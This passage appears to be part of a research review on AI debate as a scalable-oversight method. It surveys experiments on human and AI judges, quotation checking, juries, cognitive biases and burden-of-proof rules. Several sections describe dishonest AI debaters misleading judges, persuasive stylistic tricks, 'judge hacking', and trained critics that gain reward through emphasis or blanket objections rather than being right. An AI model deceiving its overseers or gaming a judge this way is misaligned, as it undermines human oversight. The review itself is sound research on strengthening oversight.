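AI debaters did better in a larger experiment the following year. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used stories that the judge couldn't read. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Every debate ended after three rounds, whether or not the judge felt ready. Each debater could write up to 150 words per turn and a lone consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. The judge saw genuine quotations in green and all others in yellow.

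The researchers began with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with a debate and 78% with a single consultant, who was wrong half the time. In a separate test, people who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time. The consultant therefore helped considerably, perhaps because the consultant also had to produce quotations.

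In some debates, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. The researchers were surprised that this made no difference to accuracy, because such a judge can direct the debaters to whatever is still in doubt. This wasn't a test of a burden-of-proof rule, since the judges weren't told to demand proof of particular claims. But letting a judge demand more from the debaters doesn't seem to be enough to improve the verdict.

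Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters mislead the judge. Across 20 debaters, AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because skill helped the side with the right answer more. The judges became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive. The evidence from human judges is more limited but consistent with the debate result, since people were less accurate when two weaker sets of AI debaters argued the cases. This supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least when a line from the story can refute it.

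### What a checked quotation does

Software checked quotations for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. A match shows that the words are in the story but not that they support the debater's claim. A dishonest debater can still choose a real but misleading passage, and the honest debater then has to find a better one. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question.

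Nevertheless, 13 of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire partway through the project said that they relied mostly on quotations. To measure the effect of quotations, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of the debate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues expect that without quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that the judge couldn't disprove. They didn't repeat this test with human judges.

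Khan and colleagues also set up something close to a burden of production in their prompts. They told debaters to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotations, and told AI judges to trust only quotations that the software had verified. To check whether an AI judge followed this instruction, they altered finished debates on 150 questions. In some, they changed only the labels on one side's verified quotations, marking them as unverified. With an early version of the prompt, the judge was about as accurate as before, so it was ignoring the labels. With more explicit instructions, its accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked as unverified and low when the right side's were.

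This is one of the few direct tests of whether a judge obeys a rule about evidence. It shows that wording matters and that an AI judge can enforce a burden of production it would otherwise ignore. However, the researchers also changed the prompt's advice on how to reason, and they reported only how the judge reacted to altered labels, not how much the stricter prompt improved verdicts in ordinary debates. Accuracy was also low when the side arguing for the right answer lost its labels, so a copying error could badly hurt an honest debater's chances.

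### Confidence as a standard of proof

Khan and colleagues' human judges also stated their confidence in each verdict, so anyone using the verdicts could set a standard of proof afterwards. Accepting only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

In 100 debates, judges who are right 88% of the time make 12 mistakes. The threshold sets aside 35 verdicts and keeps 65, about four of which are wrong. It therefore prevents about eight mistakes but also discards about 27 right answers.

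The discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time, even though the judges had given them less than 75% confidence. Because the judges were underconfident, the 75% threshold was stricter than it sounds. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Anyone who sets a numerical standard of proof has to know how often that judge is right at a given level of confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy can differ between moderate and extreme confidence.

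### Judges who start with a wrong belief

A judge who has never read the story has little reason to prefer one answer over the other. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But on most questions of public importance, judges already have a belief about the answer, and it may be false.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They grouped the human judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better in that study, though with smaller gains than in their own experiment. Participants in Rahman's study each judged more than one debate, so one debate could have influenced how they judged the next.

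In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound, or that no one had. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some research and gave up. After reading a debate about the narrower question, they answered it again.

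Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. There was no hidden text and no software to check quotations. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that American regulators prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973, three years before the Concorde airliner entered service. The other argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The instructions told participants not to look anything up, so they had to decide from the debate and what they already knew.

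The researchers kept responses from 507 people across five experiments. The main debate result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who questioned a lone consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the judges started below 50%

People who guess between two answers should be right half the time, so a starting accuracy of 41.3% needs explaining. It is a result of how the researchers composed the group. They wanted about half the judges to hold the wrong general belief, and where the groups were uneven, they randomly removed responses from the larger one. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably also get the question about banning them wrong. Before the debate, judges with the right general belief answered 61.7% of the narrower questions correctly, and those with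 the wrong one answered 20.0% correctly. If *g* is the share of judges with the right general belief, the starting accuracy in per cent is

61.7*g* + 20.0(1 − *g*).

Of the 92 judges, 47 started with the right belief, which puts accuracy before the debate at 41.3%. The size of the gain also depends on this share. After the debate, judges who had started with the right belief were right 70.2% of the time, and the others 44.4%. If 80% of the judges had started with the right belief, accuracy would have risen from about 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. If only 20% had, it would have risen from about 28% to 50%, a gain of 21 points. The published gain therefore describes an evenly divided group, not the public at large. In the consultancy group, 60% started with the right belief, which partly explains its higher initial accuracy.

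Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. This difference shows that the debate did more than confuse judges into guessing, which would also have raised accuracy, from 41% to 50%. The consultant changed more minds (34 of 80, compared with 23 of 92), but judges switched about as often when they had been wrong (41%) as when they had been right (44%).

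Debate moved judges toward the right answer, but not very far. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant by itself.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak because their accuracy wasn't significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

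Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58.2 to 67.9. Among people who had read debates, confidence was a fair guide to accuracy, but a worse one than in the experiment with hidden stories. The most confident 28%, who reported at least 85, were right only three times out of four. People who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain about four points more from it, though this could be chance.

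| Study | What ended the debate | Limit on each debater's turn | Support for claims | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with a consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | The judge's choice | 750 characters | Checked quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Three fixed rounds | 150 words | Checked quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Three fixed rounds | 100 words | The debater's word | 57.6% | 48.8% |

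The checked quotations may not explain the whole difference between 88% and 57.6%, because the studies also differed in their judges, questions and debaters. Khan and colleagues selected their judges carefully and gave them weeks of practice, while Carro and colleagues' participants judged one debate each, and about half of them started with a false belief.

### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges responded to these debates less consistently than people did. Most of the larger models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before the debates, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues imitated a judge with a mistaken belief by writing the belief into the model's instructions.

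The debate then corrected some models and made others worse. Among judges with the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, though that could be due to chance. With a lone consultant, Sonnet's accuracy rose when it held the wrong belief and fell when it held the right one, as if it were deferring to whoever spoke. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to stay true to its assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the instruction to keep its belief.

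The smallest models had a more basic failing, which was that their verdicts depended on which argument they read first. When its instructions didn't include a belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time if the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% if it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The debaters had written simultaneously, so the order was no evidence of who was right. A burden-of-proof rule cannot correct this kind of error. Khan and colleagues found a similar weakness in their AI judges but very little of it in people who read debates.

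### When a jury helps

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for using a jury instead of a single judge in AI debates. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury could reduce that risk. If the jurors share a bias, a majority vote won't correct it, however many jurors there are.

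The arithmetic behind this comes from a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each juror has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. A majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If each juror is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of seven about 87%. But if all the jurors make the same mistakes, a jury of any size is right only 70% of the time.

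A majority vote is less accurate than a single juror on questions where each juror is likely to be wrong. If each juror has only a 30% chance of being right about a claim, a majority of three is right about 22% of the time and a majority of seven about 13%. In a recursive debate, a dishonest debater can steer towards such a claim. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think the crucial measure is a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater could reach, not its average performance.

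Several people judged each question in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, so the researchers could calculate how accurate a vote among them would have been. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a different debate, because the AI debaters argued the question afresh every time. Pooling the votes therefore cancelled out some of the honest debater's weak performances as well as the judges' mistakes, and the researchers couldn't tell which effect mattered more. A jury that reads a single transcript would probably gain less.

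Carro and colleagues came closer to that case. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, and used their existing verdicts to work out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%.

Voting explains some of the difference between this 19-point gain and the smaller gain for single judges, because a majority vote exaggerates whichever way the individuals lean. If individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, a gain of 13 points, the accuracy of a majority vote of three independent jurors rises from about 43% to 62%, a gain of 19 points. The individuals in these groups did gain 13 points on balance. Final accuracy is the fairer comparison, and by that measure voting had little or no advantage, since 63.0% of the people in a separate condition were right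 after reading a debate alone.

Those people then discussed the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, with a researcher keeping order. Their accuracy barely changed, at 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another condition, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence again rose by about five points. A lone consultant also made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

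Panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, mostly voted for the belief that researchers had given to the majority. When two of the three had the wrong belief in their instructions, the majority vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate, so the debate did not reduce the error they shared. When two had the right belief, the majority vote was right 88.9% of the time before the debate and 95.5% afterwards. Panels of seven did not do significantly better.

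Making these identical judges agree on one verdict lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. More than half of the judges who were in the minority after the debate switched sides, compared with 5% of those in the majority. If a jury must be unanimous to declare a claim proved, pressure to agree could produce agreement that has little to do with the evidence.

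In mixed panels, where seven judges came from a pool of five models and had different personal profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, accuracy fell slightly after discussion. This fits the argument of Voudouris and colleagues, but the judges in mixed panels differed in both model and profile, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels, the arrangement the jury theorem describes.

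### What short debates and hidden stories leave out

None of these experiments gave a debater much opportunity to flood the judge. In a 150-word turn, a debater could make ten bare assertions of 15 words each. If each answer took 60 words, the opponent could answer only five in the two remaining rounds. Some claims could therefore go unanswered, but the judge could read the whole debate in a few minutes. Khan and colleagues tried longer arguments of 300 to 350 words in an early experiment. Across all their early and final experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%. This is weak evidence that longer arguments don't make judges much less accurate, but both sides had the same limits, and no one had trained the debaters to use the extra words for flooding.

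The closest evidence about dropped claims comes from debates that judges got wrong. The honest debater had not responded adequately to the other side in 26% of these debates in Khan and colleagues' study and 21% in Michael and colleagues'. Human judges may therefore count an unanswered claim against a debater who is right. But the researchers looked for these lapses only in debates with wrong verdicts. If honest debaters neglected just as many points in the debates they won, the lapses don't explain the wrong verdicts.

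Hidden stories also make the burden of production unusually easy to meet. The evidence is in one text of moderate length that both debaters have, and a computer can confirm a quotation instantly. Even so, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong. A long proof or a research plan may have a flaw that no single line reveals. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with simulators and physics claims with experimental data, but they tested neither.

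The researchers tested debates where the judge had the same information and ability as the debaters, but only with GPT-4 in all three roles. On nine of ten standard question sets, GPT-4 was less accurate after judging a debate than when it answered alone using the best of several methods. The researchers suspect that a judge with its own knowledge of a subject can ignore the debate entirely.

Every question in these human experiments also had two possible answers, one of them right. A judge who thought neither debater had proved anything could still pick the more likely answer and be correct. So these judges, unlike the historian, never had to decide what to conclude from an unproven case.

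## What sways human judges regardless of the truth, and do instructions help?

Debaters who are forbidden to invent evidence can still choose how to present it, and a presentation that impresses the judge helps the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right. Courts try to protect jurors from this influence by instructing them on how to weigh evidence and how much proof to require. Researchers have measured the influence in AI debates, but most of what they know about instructions comes from mock trials.

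### The same case in a more persuasive style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) built debates from four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the original puzzle had suspected most. The judges saw only the debate, not the story.

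Each debater set out facts that favoured its side, then made its accusation, then replied to its opponent. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts or add new evidence in the reply, so the rules already barred two of the tactics that a burden of proof might restrain. They then rewrote one debater's accusation and reply in one of four styles and left the rest of the debate unchanged.

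| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its case around the facts it had stated at the start | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Relied repeatedly on one kind of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding terms that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Used more words than it needed and gave one extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |

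For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues made one ordinary debate and 16 restyled ones, or 68 debates in all. Each of the four styles appeared in two versions on the side of the truth and two on the other side. Before showing the debates to people, the researchers had six language models judge them. They kept a restyled debate only if at least one model moved towards the restyled side and none moved away. Because the restyled debates were selected for swaying model judges, the results may overstate the effect of ordinary jargon or padding.

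The researchers analysed verdicts from 369 people, who judged one debate each. Across the four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the restyled side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single style had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each style, too few to show which style sways judges most.

The first speaker won 66.9% of debates when using one of the styles and 49.7% when the opponent used one. The average shift of 8.6 points is half that difference. But only second speakers did better with a style, winning 50.3% of debates compared with 29.2% of ordinary debates. First speakers won 70.8% of ordinary debates, so using a style didn't help them. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this contrast between first and second speakers could be partly chance.

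Judges were right about 51% of the time in both ordinary and restyled debates, which is no better than chance. The researchers gave the styles to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so accuracy didn't fall. The styles would still distort training, because a debater would earn reward for style whether or not its answer was right. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use the styles and didn't test whether training would produce them. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic did learn to use bold text and emphatic language through training.

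Liu and colleagues also warn that debaters could sway a judge more by tailoring their arguments to that judge. Their debaters knew nothing about the judges, and Carro and colleagues hid their judges' prior beliefs from the debaters.

### What the judges noticed and relied on

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked whether either side had argued in a biased way. About 55% of people who had read a restyled debate said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly named the restyled side, and 11% also named the style.

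People who correctly identified the side using the style had voted for it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Spotting the style may have protected them, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased after voting against it. Either way, they were no better at finding the culprit (52% were right, against 51% of the others). Distrusting a debater for its style doesn't help a judge when that debater is right half the time.

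Confidence and experience were not signs of accuracy either. Judges who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Judges who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least.

The researchers also sorted 242 written explanations by what each judge mainly relied on. The largest group, 92 people, cited opportunity, such as access or an alibi. Another 56 cited physical evidence, and 38 cited a suspect's behavior. Of those who relied on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of everyone else.

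Most of this difference comes from one story, so it gives only limited support to a rule that debaters must produce evidence. In the necklace mystery, the thief's pointed heels had left dents in the carpet, while the innocent suspect had suspiciously large pockets. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. In the quarterback mystery, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the styles, since 31 of the 45 who relied on it in restyled debates chose the restyled side.

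### Judges who know which answer the AI prefers

A judge may also lean towards an answer because the AI system being supervised gave it. Most debate experiments hide which answer the system would choose on its own, but a developer checking its own model would often know. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who saw a model's answers and knew they were usually but not always right.

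In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right for three of the four. All participants could question the model, and half first read arguments it had written for both options, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

Participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, while always accepting the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which wasn't a significant difference. But on the questions the model got wrong, reading both arguments made people more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result in 2024 with AI judges, which caught more of a debater's wrong choices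 when an opponent argued against those choices.

In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had caught contradictions in the model's answers, worked out the right answer by questioning the model in several ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work on a model that gave consistent answers.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. By the end, they had become more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent this. Half the participants also had an AI-written list of points to look up. They were right 73% of the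 time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten other people who researched the questions with no AI help were also right 73% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated support for any detail of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. For example, someone checking an argument about a contract might confirm that the case it cites exists and then trust what the model concluded from that case. Another possibility is that online sources also mislead people on the questions the model got wrong.

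These participants in effect presumed that the model's answer was correct. This was reasonable, since the answer was right three times out of four, but a judge who always accepts the model's answer will never catch an error.

### Being stricter and being better

Telling these judges to demand more proof might only make them reject more answers, both right and wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily the judge says "proved".

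The theory supposes that every answer leaves the judge with an impression of how strong it is. Right answers tend to leave stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some cut-off. Let *H* be the share of right answers the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

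where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The judge's ability is *d*′, which is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The cut-off is *c*, and a higher value means a stricter judge.

The numbers below are invented. Each judge hears debates about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | *d*′ | *c* |
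|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no instruction about the burden | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Must refuse unless the proposer proves the answer | 50 | 16 | 67% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is better at telling right from wrong | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 |

The burden instruction removes 34 false acceptances and adds 34 false rejections, so the judge is right as often as before. It may still be worth having, depending on which error is worse. If each false acceptance has a weight of 3 and each false rejection a weight of 1, the weighted error total falls from 166 to 98. If the weights are swapped, it rises from 98 to 166. An experiment that counted only false acceptances would make the instruction look very successful in both cases.

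*d*′ can also describe the ordinary debates in the detective experiment, if choosing the first speaker counts as accepting. Judges chose the first speaker 75% of the time when that side was right and 68% when it was wrong. Their *d*′ was only about 0.2, and they strongly favoured whoever spoke first. Liu and colleagues report this as an effect of speaking order, but they never reversed the order within a story. With only four stories, the first accusation may just have been more plausible.

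### Warnings to jurors

Courts have tried to make jurors better judges of eyewitnesses, who are often confident but wrong. In 2012, New Jersey introduced a detailed instruction in which the judge explains how memory fails and which police procedures make an identification unreliable. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested it on 335 people who watched a video of a mock murder trial.

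The case depended on a witness who had picked the defendant from a set of photographs. In the strong version, the officer showed the witness eight photographs and didn't know which man was the suspect. In the weak version, the officer showed only five, knew which man was the suspect, and told the witness afterwards that the choice was right. With a standard instruction, 26% of jurors convicted on the strong identification and 23% on the weak one. With the New Jersey instruction, the figures were 12% and 9%.

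The instruction roughly halved convictions, but jurors were still almost as likely to convict on bad evidence as on good. Their *d*′ was about 0.1 with the standard instruction and 0.2 with the new one, which isn't a meaningful difference. Jurors in every group thought they had understood the judge's instructions, rating their comprehension above 5.5 out of 6 on average.

An older and shorter warning did worse in an experiment by the psychologist Edith Greene that Papailiou and colleagues describe. It cut the conviction rate on strong testimony from 41% to 7%, while the rate on weak testimony stayed at 3%, so jurors who heard the warning hardly distinguished between the two. Expert witnesses who testify about memory tend to have a similar effect. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a research summary in which such testimony made jurors more sceptical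 in ten of 12 studies from before 1995. It made them better at telling good identifications from bad in only two of the eight studies that could test this.

Teaching jurors how to judge eyewitness identifications can work better than warning them. Papailiou and colleagues also describe a study in which 293 students read about a murder trial, some after a 24-slide lesson. Among those who saw the lesson, 55% convicted when the testimony was strong and 16% when it was weak. Among those given standard instructions, about 30% convicted in either case.

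None of these warnings changed the burden of proof. The mock jurors in the New Jersey experiment always had to decide whether the prosecutor had proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Still, the experiments are a reason to expect that a judge told to "be careful" or "demand proof" will become stricter before becoming more accurate.

### Standards of proof in words and numbers

An instruction about the standard of proof may not make people stricter. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews experiments on three standards: preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. When the definitions included a probability, jurors found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, as the law intends, but definitions that used only words didn't have this effect.

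A number can therefore move the cut-off where a phrase does not, but this doesn't show that more verdicts were correct. *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) tested whether people decided more accurately when "more probable than not" came with the figure of 51%. In a mock civil trial, 67 law students decided liability on evidence that made it 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. McKinlay concluded that probabilistic evidence still led to incorrect decisions.

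This suggests that telling the human judge of an AI debate "the proposer has the burden of proof" might change very little, while telling them "refuse unless you are at least 75% sure" might change a lot.

### Helping people notice a dodged question

Evasion is easier to define than weak evidence, because a listener only has to compare the answer with the question. People often fail to do this. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton showed people a mock political debate in which a speaker always gave the same answer, about health care. Some viewers heard the moderator ask about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drugs. Afterwards, everyone tried to pick the question they had heard from four options.

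Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% remembered the question correctly when the speaker answered it, but only 39% did when the speaker dodged it. Many of the others believed that the moderator had asked about health care, the topic of the speaker's answer. In a separate experiment, people noticed the dodge more often when the question had been about terrorism, which is further from health care, and they then rated the speaker worse. When a dodge succeeded, the speaker's ratings did not suffer. Viewers also preferred a fluent answer to the wrong question over a hesitant answer to the right one, so an honest debater who struggles with a hard question may look worse than one who avoids it.

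Instructions did help here. Among viewers told to watch whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered the question when the speaker dodged it. The published figures imply that close to 90% remembered it when the speaker answered. The instruction therefore seems to have helped people tell dodges from answers, rather than making them suspicious of everyone.

Keeping the question on the screen during the answer worked even better, raising recall of the dodged question from 39% to 88%. Some of that gain may come from having longer to read the question, since Rogers and Norton tested whether viewers remembered it and didn't ask them whether the speaker had evaded it.

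The New Jersey instruction also told people what to look for, but they had to remember a long spoken list and apply it to a trial they had already watched. The on-screen question gave viewers one thing to compare, when they needed it. An AI debate could similarly display each question or objection beside the reply, much as competitive debate judges do on their flow sheets. This might have helped in OpenAI's physics debates, where judges lost track of which objections the dishonest debaters had answered. Liu and colleagues also propose that judges go through the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding, but they haven't tested this.

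### A direct test of a burden rule

No AI debate experiment appears to have changed who bears the burden of proof while keeping everything else the same. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* gave every AI judge the same prompt, which included a rule against placing a higher burden on one side, so the results can't show what the rule did. Elasky and colleagues removed a burden-like instruction from their AI judges' prompt, but they removed three others at the same time, so its separate effect is unknown. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists human trials of cross-examination and of prover-estimator debate among its open problems, but not burden rules.

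A direct test could use debates between a proposer and a critic about questions with known answers, with the proposer right half the time. Researchers would fix the transcripts in advance and assign each judge at random to one of four instructions:

- Decide whether the answer is right.
- The proposer must prove the answer. Refuse it unless you are at least 75% sure that it is right.
- The critic must prove that the answer is wrong. Accept it unless you are at least 75% sure that it is wrong.
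- Decide whether the answer is right, after a short lesson with examples of supported and unsupported claims.

The lesson would test whether teaching judges to check claims has more effect than assigning a burden of proof. *Evaluating witness testimony* reports a similar experiment, in which mock jurors read strong or weak eyewitness evidence and received no direction, a basic warning or a training direction.

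Each judge would give a verdict and a probability that the answer is right. If a burden rule only moves the cut-off, it will change the verdicts but not the probabilities. Some judges could also receive the rule before reading the debate and others afterwards. If the rule improves *d*′ only when it comes first, it is probably changing what people look for as they read. At the end, judges should say who wins if the arguments are evenly balanced, because the New Jersey experiment suggests that their own sense of having understood the rule is a poor check.

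Researchers could test whether the rules protect judges from particular tactics by preparing several versions of each debate. In one, both sides would argue plainly. In others, the dishonest side would flood the judge with claims, dodge a question or assert something without support. The debates should cover many questions, with the speaking order reversed in half of them. Researchers should keep the versions that fail to sway an AI judge.

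Such a test would need more judges than most debate experiments have had. Suppose an instruction raises *d*′ from 1 to 1.5, half the improvement in the invented table. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 240 independent verdicts on right answers and 240 on wrong ones under each instruction, or roughly 1,900 in all. Comparing an instruction's effect across tactics would take more verdicts.

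Fixed transcripts also don't show how debaters would adapt to the rule. If the proposer has to prove its answer, a critic may learn to object to everything, as the critics trained by Wells and colleagues did. So researchers would need to train separate debaters under each rule and measure the judges' *d*′ again on the new debates.
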